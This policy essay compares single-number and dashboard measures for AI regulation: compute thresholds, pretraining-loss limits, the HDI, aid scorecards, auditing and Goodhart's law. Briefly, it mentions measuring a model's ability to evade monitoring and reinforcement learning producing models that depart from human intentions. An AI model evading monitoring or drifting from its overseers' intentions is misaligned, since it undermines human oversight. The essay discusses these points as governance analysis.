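Training compute accounts for a shrinking part of what makes a model capable, so regulators have reason to look at other numbers as well. But officials find a list harder to apply than a single figure, and each added number increases the difficulty.

An official can compare one figure with a threshold and get a yes or no. A developer planning a run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations knows today that the EU's duties will apply and that California's will not. If there are two figures, one above its threshold and one below, somebody has to decide which matters more, and the developer has to guess what they will decide. A single figure also makes a better headline. A newspaper can report that GDP fell by 0.3%, and voters can blame the government, but few readers would follow ten indicators moving in different directions.

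Training compute is one physical quantity, so it leaves out everything else about a model. A composite index covers more, but a gain in one component can cancel a loss in another. If incomes rise while voting rights shrink, an index that averages the two may not change. An index of human influence could fail this way if, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, living standards rise in the early stages of disempowerment while people's role in decisions declines.

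### The AI Act's number and its list

The EU's AI Act uses both forms. It combines the presumption at 10²⁵ training operations with seven criteria in Annex XIII, which the European Commission can use to designate a model below the threshold:

- the number of parameters, another name for a model's weights
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
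- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results of capability tests, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

A model is presumed to meet the reach criterion once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The annex sets no other fixed values, gives the criteria no weights, and does not specify how many a model must meet. Training compute is also one of the criteria, so a count of 9 × 10²⁴ can still weigh against a developer even though it is below the threshold.

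The number and the list differ mainly in who has to make the argument. If a model took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, its developer must persuade the Commission that it is an exception. If it took 5 × 10²⁴, the Commission must explain why the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months.

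The combination gives most developers a predictable answer and lets officials correct the worst mistakes, but developers just below the threshold get less certainty. A company whose model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations and has 12,000 business users cannot tell from the Act whether the Commission will designate it, because wide reach is only one of seven criteria.

### A limit on pretraining loss

In late 2026, AI companies faced a similar choice over limits on their own work. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use pretraining loss to compare their progress and set shared safety standards.

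Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step, the model gives a probability to the piece of text that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model would have a perplexity of 4. It is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely options.

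Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He did not suggest a value for the first limit or a starting date (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). But OpenAI did publish its own scores for the first time, with GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and its latest models below 0.8.

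Loss has some of the advantages of training compute, since it is a single figure that developers already track. It also reflects better algorithms, which lower the loss without adding operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra calling perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

Choosing the value would be difficult. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, also quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Loss has also fallen at an uneven pace. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models that OpenAI had measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Their fitted line falls by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Developers would have taken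 more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the best existing model at the earlier rate, and less than four months at the later one. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the concern that some of the acceleration could come from the way OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small.

### Kaplan's objection

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but considered loss a flawed basis for a limit. Loss describes a model at the end of pretraining, so it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant.

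OpenAI's models show how much loss leaves out. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses of about 0.902 to 0.904, yet score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

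The scores come from a company arguing its own case, but other evidence points the same way. Epoch AI publicly compared GPT-4o and o1 and found a similar jump in science and mathematics. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining changed little at OpenAI in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

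Kaplan's other two objections are that companies could respond by worsening the loss figure without making the model weaker, or by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his evidence for the second objection, which is that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and flawed ones seem to have contributed to some recent incidents.

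Kaplan would therefore supplement loss with measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies. His dashboard would still include a composite, since he suggests measuring capability with a benchmark index like Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Lorica similarly thinks AI's share of the work on new models and people's ability to monitor them deserve at least as much attention as the usual scores.

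A set of limits also needs a rule for combining them. Suppose developers had agreed on a loss limit of 0.89 and a capability limit of 145. A rule that stopped any model crossing either limit would stop GPT-4.5 for its loss and o3 for its score, while a rule that required crossing both would stop neither. In this example, the choice between these rules would matter more than moderate changes to the limits.

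### An imperfect limit as a start

The AI Futures Project thinks Pachocki's limit would be useful despite its faults. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version in which developers train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They expect developers could amend a common standard once they had one. The limit does not cover later training, which they regard as a reason to add further limits. They would want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, but Pachocki's essay does not name one.

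Larsen and colleagues still prefer other proposals. Reinforcement learning may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could build stronger systems despite the limit. Companies could also keep discovering better training algorithms without using them, then apply them all at once and catch up quickly if they broke the agreement or the limit expired. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit algorithmic research too.

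Larsen and colleagues disagree with Kaplan mainly about what companies would do under a partial limit. Kaplan fears it would push work into a riskier kind of training. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge this effect but think the benefit of a standard probably outweighs it. No industry-wide limit has tested either prediction. Pachocki also proposes relying on a crude number more heavily than Heim and Koessler would. A company that crosses a compute threshold usually has to do paperwork and tests, whereas one that crossed a loss limit would break a promise to stop, even if its model turned out to be harmless.

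### Why the Human Development Index is one number

People looking for alternatives to GDP have argued for much longer about whether to use a single number. The best-known alternative, the Human Development Index (HDI), appeared in 1990 in the first *Human Development Report* of the UN Development Programme. The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq, who created the report, wanted a measure as crude as gross national product that took more account of people's lives. Amartya Sen, the economist who helped him design the index, at first objected that one number could not capture such a complicated subject. Haq replied that only a single number could draw attention away from national income, and Sen later agreed.

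The HDI covers health, education and income. Since 2010, its makers have converted each of them to a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied the results:

HDI = (H × E × Y)^(1/3)

H is (life expectancy − 20) / (85 − 20). E is the average of two fractions, the years of schooling a child can expect divided by 18 and the average years of schooling adults completed divided by 15. Y is (ln income − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100), where income is gross national income per person in dollars, adjusted for prices. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling income adds the same amount to Y in a poor country as in a rich one.

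A country with a life expectancy of 72, expected schooling of 13.5 years, completed schooling of 9 years and an income of $12,000 has an H of 52/65, or 0.8. Its E is the average of 0.75 and 0.6, or 0.675, and its Y is about 0.723. The product of the three is 0.391 and its cube root is 0.731, which the UN classes as high human development.

The exponent gives the three parts equal weight. The economist Fleurbaey (2026) explains in *On dashboards and indicators*, a policy brief for the International Panel on Social Progress, that the makers followed a convention of weighting parts equally when there is no reason to prefer one. They did not derive the weights from evidence or an ethical theory.

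The HDI also values a year of life differently in different countries, even though its formula uses equal weights. If life expectancy in the example fell by one year, income would have to rise by about $1,180 per person to keep the index at the same level. In a country with a life expectancy of 60 and an income of $1,000, a rise of about $61 would be enough. The economist Martin Ravallion criticised the 2010 formula for valuing longevity far less in poor countries than in rich ones. Few readers of the annual ranking would guess that it contains this judgement.

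### From one index to a dashboard

In 2008, French president Nicolas Sarkozy set up a commission, led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, on measuring economic performance and social progress. Its 2009 report favoured dashboards, especially for sustainability. The commissioners compared the problem to driving a car. A driver needs to know both the speed and how much fuel is left, and a gauge that added the two together would be useless.

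They were less firm on quality of life. Demand for a single measure was strong, so they recommended, in a passage Fleurbaey quotes, that statistical offices provide the data for several summary indexes. They criticized large dashboards for mixing unrelated indicators, often without showing which matter most, and for lacking the appeal of one headline figure. They also objected that makers of composite indexes usually publish the weights but seldom justify the values behind them.

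A UN expert group made a similar compromise in May 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres had asked it to find measures that go beyond GDP, and its report, *Counting what Counts*, proposes a dashboard with four pillars. Lennon's *GDP up, satisfaction down* lists them as foundational principles such as peace and human rights; current well-being; equity and inclusion; and sustainability and resilience. The group recommends developing a limited set of headline indicators that policymakers and the public could follow more easily, but it does not rank countries. It also wants governments to build national dashboards into their decisions.

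Choosing a short list of headline indicators settles some of the weighting without a formula, because indicators left off the list get little or no weight in public debate, even if statisticians keep publishing them. The choice is therefore likely to be as contentious as choosing the weights in an index.

### The weights inside a decision

Fleurbaey argues that anyone who makes consistent decisions from a dashboard has in mind a single ranking of the possible combinations of results, even if they never write it down. A numerical formula can represent that ranking, but an official who has only the dashboard must construct the formula alone.

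In an imaginary example, country A scores 0.9 for health and 0.6 for education, and country B scores 0.7 and 0.85. The table gives the countries' weighted averages for each weight on health, with the rest of the weight on education.

| Weight on health | Country A | Country B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.79 | B |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.775 | B |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.76 | A |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.745 | A |

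The order changes when health has a weight of 5/9, or about 56%. An aid official who sees only the separate scores and gives a grant to A is acting as if health had a weight above 56%. Suppose she then chooses a country with 0.7 for health and 0.75 for education over one with 0.8 and 0.6. That choice fits only a weight below 60%. Together, her two decisions imply a weight between 56% and 60%, although she may never have thought about it.

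The weights can change the order only when the indicators rank A and B differently, which is also when an official most needs guidance. If A had scored at least as well as B in both subjects and better in one, A would have been ahead under any positive weights.

The argument assumes that officials are consistent, and they may not be. If they aren't, their decisions contain no ranking to uncover. A legislature may be inconsistent even if each of its members is consistent. Suppose three parties of equal size rank three policies. The first prefers X to Y to Z, the second Y to Z to X, and the third Z to X to Y. Two of the three parties prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No formula can represent these votes, because X would need to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X.

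The weights in a hidden ranking may also vary. After choosing A over B, the official might prefer a country with 0.7 and 0.65 to one with 0.8 and 0.6. With fixed weights, that second choice requires a weight on health below a third, which contradicts the first choice. But a formula that gave extra credit for very good health could explain both. Fleurbaey claims only that some formula exists, and an outsider might need to see many decisions to work it out.

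Another objection is that people disagree about what a good society is, so no single index can represent all their views. Fleurbaey agrees and proposes separate indexes for egalitarians, libertarians, utilitarians and people who care most about equal opportunity, each based on that group's theory and with a dashboard to explain its changes. These indexes would sometimes conflict. A tax on the rich that paid for benefits could raise the egalitarian index and lower the libertarian one, which counts people as worse off when the state takes a larger share of their market income. A legislature would still have to choose between the indexes if it wanted to attach a duty to one.

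This may be an advantage in a parliamentary debate, since members are there to argue about such priorities. But it is a problem when an official must make a single decision about a company or a country. The affected party cannot predict a decision that depends on the official's unstated weights, and would struggle to challenge it in court. Publishing the weights exposes them to criticism, but it at least lets critics see what they are objecting to.

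### A dashboard with a pass mark

The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency that Congress created in 2004, found a way to base decisions on a dashboard. It gives five-year grants, often worth hundreds of millions of dollars, to poor countries whose governments meet certain standards. Each year it has published a scorecard for every candidate country.

The version introduced for the 2012 fiscal year had 20 indicators in three groups: six on just and democratic government, six on investment in people, such as immunisation and girls' schooling, and eight on economic freedom, such as trade policy and inflation. On most of them, a country passed by scoring above the median for countries with similar incomes. A few had absolute thresholds, such as an inflation rate of no more than 15%.

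To pass the whole scorecard, a country had to meet three conditions:

1. It passed at least 10 of the 20 indicators.
2. It passed the indicator for control of corruption.
3. It passed at least one of the indicators for political rights and civil liberties.

The first condition weighs all 20 indicators equally, but the other two work as vetoes. A country that passed 19 indicators but failed on corruption failed the scorecard, while one that passed only 10, including corruption and civil liberties, passed it. An average would have let a high score on education make up for a low score on corruption. A dashboard of human influence could use a similar veto, so that rising incomes could not make up for a loss of political rights.

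Comparing countries with the median spared the corporation from deciding how much corruption was too much, but a government could reduce corruption and still fail because others in its group had improved faster. About half of the countries in a group would pass even if all of them were getting worse. This would be a serious weakness in an indicator of human influence, because AI could reduce that influence in many countries at once. A country slightly below the median on corruption may also be no worse than one slightly above it, since the World Bank estimates used in the scorecard have wide margins of error.

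The corporation's board made the final decision. Besides the scorecard, it considered the available money and the chance of reducing poverty, and it could make exceptions. In its first year it selected Georgia, which did not meet the criteria but had a new reforming government. The scorecard thus worked more like the AI Act's presumption than a fixed limit, although it reduced 20 indicators to a single pass or fail.

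Researchers have looked for evidence that governments changed their policies to pass the scorecard. Doug Johnson and Tristan Zajonc found in 2006 that candidate countries improved 25% more of the indicators after the corporation's creation than a comparison group did. Their data covered only the first few years, and the two groups differed in ways that could have affected the results. In 2012, Hannes Öhler, Peter Nunnenkamp and Axel Dreher found that corruption scores improved soon after the programme was announced, but the effect weakened as governments became less certain about when and how much they would be paid. Bradley Parks and Zachary Rice later surveyed officials and development experts in about 100 countries, who ranked the scorecard among the more influential outside assessments of their governments. People who work on aid may overestimate how much it matters, so the survey is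 weaker evidence than an observed change in policy.

Together, these studies suggest that a pass-or-fail dashboard can influence governments when a large reward depends on it. But in April 2025, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency moved to shut the corporation down. The administration later let some grants continue, including one to Nepal, but governments had learned that passing the scorecard did not guarantee the money.

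## Who can check the number

The Millennium Challenge Corporation took its indicators from outside bodies such as the World Bank, so candidate governments did not grade themselves. AI developers, however, mostly grade themselves. When a company tells a regulator how many operations it used to train a model, the regulator usually has no separate count to compare with the figure.

Checking a number requires the raw records behind it and the skill to repeat the calculation. The table shows who has both for the main indicators.

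| Indicator | Who holds the raw data | Who calculates the figure | Who could catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, and any cloud company that rents it chips | The developer | The cloud company, or an auditor who can read the logs |
| Training cost | The developer's accounts department | The developer | A financial auditor |
| Time horizon | Outside testers such as METR | The same testers | Other testers with access to the model and the tasks |
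| GDP and government deficit | Firms, ministries and tax offices | The national statistical office | In the EU, its statistical office, Eurostat |
| Democracy indices | Specialists who rate countries | Research institutes | Other specialists, who may simply disagree |

The company that would bear the duties also calculates the compute and cost figures. Cost is easier to check than compute in one respect, because accountants already know how to compare a company's books with its suppliers' invoices. But that helps little when the books contain no separate figure for one training run.

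### Compute on the developer's word

Large training runs leave traces outside the developer's own files, such as cloud bills and electricity readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways for governments to use such traces or to build controls into chips. It concludes that the EU, the US and Britain have all relied on self-reported compute. None has an independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure is right or that a developer has reported all its runs.

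The most practical check available today is a cloud company's billing system, which already records the type of chip and the hours of use. But a bill does not show how hard the chips worked. Suppose a developer rents Nvidia A100s for 88,000 chip-weeks, enough to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations at 60% utilisation. The total would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ at full speed and 6.6 × 10²⁴ at 40%, so the bill does not show whether the model crossed the threshold. A small enough bill can rule out a crossing, since 40,000 chip-weeks would yield only about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations even at full speed.

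Billing records also miss developers that own their chips, and a developer could divide its work among several cloud companies, none of which would see the total. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster of chips, but they cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that looks for the patterns of AI training has recognised it with 95% accuracy, but according to Ansari, researchers have not systematically tested such software against people who disguise their work.

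A counter built into each chip would avoid some of these problems. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they are designed for finding faults and are not protected against tampering. One proposal would add 10,000 small security circuits to each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Time is a bigger obstacle than space on the chip. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

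Self-reports may be accurate enough for the present laws. A developer that crosses 10²⁶ operations in California mostly has to publish documents, so it would gain little by hiding a training run and could lose a lot if an employee revealed it. A developer facing a limit on its research could gain much more by reporting a false figure.

### An audited ledger of chips

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) designed a system of audits for that harder case. They want AI companies to slow down by moving chips from research on more capable models to other uses, such as serving customers. Competitors and the public would need to know that the chips had moved.

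Under the proposal, a company would keep a log of every job on its chips. Each entry would record who started the job, the type of chip, the time period and the number of chip-hours. For research jobs, the entry would also point to the code and data. For jobs in which a model answers requests, the entry would record the model, the amount of text and whether the results feed into training. The company would convert different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. Staff and AI tools would then classify each job by whether it helps make models more capable.

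The company would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would verify them. For example, a disclosure might show that 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle. The report would also include the conversion rates between types of chip, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

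Readers would also see descriptions of about 30 projects that the company had classified as unrelated to capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in that category went to capabilities research, the chance that all 30 draws would miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the share were 2%, the chance would be 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. The sample would expose large-scale mislabelling much more reliably than small-scale mislabelling, provided the descriptions were honest.

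Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They think that with extra measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% despite that pressure. An error that size would still matter under a tight limit. If the 6% is a share of total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research could be using 21%, which is two-fifths more.

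The 6% figure is the designers' own estimate for a system that has only been proposed. Larsen and Dean (2026) write on the AI Futures Project's blog that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail. The classification of projects looks like the weakest part. An auditor can check chip-hours against machine records, but whether a project improves capabilities is partly a matter of opinion, and Larsen and Dean acknowledge that they have no crisp definition.

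They also want false reports to carry consequences. A company would first include the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow, and later move it to a channel with stronger liability, such as its financial statements. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures internally to protect themselves. Executives could still lie, and employees could hide work from them.

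### Testers and raters

Outside testers already calculate time horizons, so a developer cannot simply report a flattering one. METR has also released enough data for others to redo the calculation, as the blogger ErnestScribbler did. Repeating the tests is harder. METR keeps most of its tasks private, partly because developers could train on public ones, and nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

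*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Because developers control this access, they can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit proves. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now. Several of them work for organisations that test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations could gain work if governments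 or investors demanded audits. Their account of the contracts is still valuable, because few other people have seen the arrangements from the inside.

A government that refuses to admit inspectors still cannot easily stop political scientists abroad from rating its democracy, whereas an AI developer can prevent outside tests by withholding its model. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based in Sweden, asks several specialists on each country the same questions, such as how far the government interferes with the press. They choose answers from a fixed scale, and a statistical model combines them, adjusting for some raters being stricter than others.

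*The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (Skaaning and Hudson, 2026) describes indices that International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation, compiles from 155 indicators covering 174 countries since 1975. V-Dem is one source for the indices. Some indicators are counts, such as voter turnout, while others come from expert surveys or from analysts who apply written standards. Anyone can download the country scores and almost all of the underlying indicators to check the arithmetic.

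The ratings are much harder to check, because there is no record of the true level of press freedom to compare them with. International IDEA therefore publishes a margin of uncertainty with almost all its scores. If a country's score falls from 0.62 to 0.58 and each figure has a margin of 0.05 either way, the ranges overlap so much that the fall might not be real, yet a law with a threshold of 0.60 would treat the country differently. The same specialists also tend to work on several indices. Skaaning, for example, is a project manager at V-Dem, so agreement between the two sets of figures is weaker confirmation than it seems.

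### Employers who decide whether a law applies to them

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. That is below the 0.8 that American employers use as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. The law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum for it.

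Whether a tool is covered depends on how much weight an employer gives it. A firm that gives a tool's score more weight than any other factor needs an audit, but a firm that uses the same software and counts the score for 40% and an interview for 60% does not. Outsiders cannot see these weights, so in practice employers decide whether the law applies to them.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition, or notified applicants by email. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell an employer that broke the law from one that had no obligation under it.

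Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but that may be mostly because employers with lower ratios did not publish. An employer with a bad result had a reason not to publish, since a discrimination case could cost much more than the maximum fine for a single continuing violation, which is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Over a longer period, up to early November 2024, Metaxa and colleagues (2025) could find only 116 audits under the law.

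The city's enforcement was also weak. The state comptroller, New York's chief financial watchdog, audited it in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. When they phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department.

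That department had not consulted the city's own technology office when judging possible violations. It has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. But employers usually rent hiring tools from vendors, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor normally has direct access to the vendor's system or training data. Better enforcement by the city would not give them that access.

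Compute thresholds avoid the worst of New York's difficulty, because the count does not depend on how customers use the model.

### Counting 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act also uses a number that companies count themselves. The European Commission can designate an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, as a "very large online platform", which brings extra duties to protect consumers and fight illegal content. Platforms report their own figures, and the Commission can ask for more information or use other data. Some reports are short, such as a two-sentence statement from the photo site Pexels that gives its average for the first half of 2026 only as "below 45 million".

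The case of the online fashion shop Zalando shows how much the definition of a user matters. Zalando sells its own goods and those of outside sellers, but only selling for others makes it a platform under the act. It put its relevant users at around 30 million, based on the value of outside sellers' sales. The Commission counted everyone who used the site, more than 83 million people. In September 2025, the EU's General Court sided with the Commission (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal*, 2025). It found that because Zalando could not separate the people who had seen outside sellers' information from those who had not, the Commission could assume that everyone had. Zalando said it would appeal, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

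Under the ruling, gaps in a company's data count against the company. An AI law could apply the same principle by requiring a developer that cannot document its chips' utilisation to report compute as if they had run at full speed.

A week later, in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the EU General Court considered the user counts that help determine the annual fees platforms pay for supervision. The Commission had set the 2023 fees using data from two firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, because the platforms' own counting methods differed and some companies claimed confidentiality. TikTok objected that the Commission should have used the platforms' reported numbers. The judges accepted that the Commission had reason to doubt the consistency of those numbers and could apply a common method.

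TikTok still won, as did Meta in a parallel case. The Commission had attached its method to each fee decision, but the law required it to set the method in a delegated act, a type of legislation that the European Parliament and the Council can object to. The court annulled the decisions but kept the fees in place for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025).

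The judges also observed that fees depend on platforms' relative sizes. If two platforms with 100 million and 50 million users split a €3 million bill in proportion, they pay €2 million and €1 million, even if the data firms overcount both by 20%. But the same overcount would put a platform with 40 million users at 48 million, above the threshold for the extra duties. A method good enough for sharing a bill may therefore be too rough for deciding whom a law covers.

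The method for counting users was still unsettled in August 2026. In *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, Brandstätter (2026) reported that smaller services and those that mix several activities could not be sure whether they crossed the threshold, and that further court rulings were pending.

### The Greek deficit

On 21 October 2009, the Greek authorities raised their figure for the 2008 deficit from 5.0% of GDP to 7.7%. Eurostat had validated the 5.0% figure six months earlier. The authorities also raised the planned deficit for 2009 from 3.7% to 12.5%, partly because of the recession and overspending in an election year. The news agency MNI reported in November 2010 that Eurostat had put the final 2009 figure at 15.4%, up from an earlier estimate of 13.6%.

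Eurostat had long doubted the Greek figures. In 2004, it found that Greece had misreported its deficit and debt in 11 ways. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) reports ten visits by its statisticians after that and five formal reservations about the data. None of this brought the figures up to the standard of other member states.

The checks failed because the EU's rules assumed that governments would cooperate in good faith. Eurostat could examine the methods of a national statistical office, but it had no audit powers and could do almost nothing about errors in the records that ministries, hospitals and social security funds passed on. The European Commission found that Greek offices had exchanged some data by telephone, without written documentation. It also found that the statistical office was not independent of the finance ministry,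 which gave Greek ministers influence over the number other governments used to judge them.

After the 2004 revelations, the Commission asked for stronger powers, but the regulation that governments adopted in 2005 gave it less than it wanted (European Commission, 2010). It asked again in 2010, and this time the governments agreed. Under the new regulation, which took effect on 19 August 2010, where Eurostat has identified significant problems with a country's data, its staff can inspect the accounts of every government body, from central ministries to local authorities and social security funds (European Parliament, *Excessive deficit procedure*).

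Greece sent revised figures on 10 November 2010 after such a visit, according to the European Commission (2011). Within a week, the euro countries' finance ministers (Eurogroup, 2010) noted that Eurostat had validated data from a newly independent Greek statistical authority. The new powers probably helped, but by then Greece also depended on emergency loans, and its lenders had good reason to insist on accurate accounts.

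### Who pays the checker

A number can be checked when somebody with access, skill and no stake in the result is paid to look. Each of the following arrangements lacked at least one of those conditions. Eurostat had skilled statisticians throughout the Greek affair but lacked access to the books. New York's employers hired independent auditors, who often could not see inside the software, and the city staff reviewing their work missed most of the problems. SensorTower and Similarweb had no platform's interests to defend but had to estimate usage without the platforms' own records.

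Bommasani and colleagues recommend a similar approach for California, "trust but verify", in which companies disclose information and outsiders test it. The Illinois law goes further with annual audits, but developers will choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the board that Congress created for accounting firms after the Enron scandal, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

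Independent checks are harder to arrange when the number describes a government. A state can require companies to submit to audits, but it decides what powers its own auditors have. Eurostat got access to national accounts only after a crisis had made false figures expensive for the other euro countries. A government whose citizens were losing influence would do its neighbours much less harm, so they would have less reason to demand access to its records.

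## How numbers are gamed, and how they go stale

Even when an auditor confirms that a company reported its training compute correctly, the number may no longer indicate what legislators thought it did. The cause can be gaming, as with Greece's deficit figures, and auditors can catch that. But they can't stop a measure from drifting out of date, as the American poverty line has. Nobody manipulated it, but it still rests on the spending habits of the 1950s.

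### What Goodhart and Campbell wrote

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, stated the better known of two laws on this subject in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The Bank had found a fairly stable relationship between interest rates, incomes and the amount of money in the economy, and hoped to use it to control the money supply, but the relationship broke down in the early 1970s. Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

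The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in 1976 from studies of American social programmes. He wrote that the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, schools paid outside contractors according to pupils' test results, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the test. Campbell also reported that President Nixon's campaign against crime mainly changed the crime figures, because police left some offences unrecorded and classed others as less serious.

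A test score rises when pupils know more, but also when they have practised that particular test. While no money depends on the score, schools have little reason to drill pupils, so differences in scores mostly reflect knowledge. Suppose ten hours of good teaching raise a class's score by 2 points and ten hours of drilling raise it by 6. Once pay depends on scores, a teacher who drills looks three times as effective as one who teaches, and the scores stop being a reliable measure of knowledge.

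A legal threshold gives people a reason to keep a number low, especially when they are near the line. French firms take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found many more firms with 49 employees than with 50, and later research suggests that part of the gap comes from firms under-reporting their size. The firms that really stayed small changed their activity rather than misreporting it, which is the distortion described in the second half of Campbell's law.

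### Whether developers can game compute

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to game because using less of it weakens the model, but this holds only while the developer's methods stay the same. Epoch AI describes several kinds of computation that improve a model but fall outside the usual definitions, as well as improvements that need almost no computation. A developer can therefore reach a similar capability with a lower counted total. Because chips are expensive, developers have a reason to look for such savings even where no law applies.

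There is no public evidence that a developer has kept a model under a threshold to avoid a law, and the light duties in current American laws give developers little reason to try. A ban would give them a stronger reason. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines a proposed international agreement that would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute. Developers could otherwise avoid the ban by training the same model with less compute, so the proposal would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Restricting research is far more intrusive than limiting compute alone.

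Heim and Koessler's claim holds in a narrower form. Compute is harder to fake than a test score because an auditor can check it against chips, bills and electricity use, but the definition of what counts is easier to exploit than they suggested.

Pretraining loss is easier to game. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model could be very capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its loss would be infinite. It would therefore never fall to a limit set on loss, however capable it was. They think auditors would easily spot this trick but might miss subtler ones, so they propose that auditors read the training code and data and try to bring out abilities that a company had hidden. They expect that gross manipulation would most likely be noticed, and that developers could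 then improve the standard.

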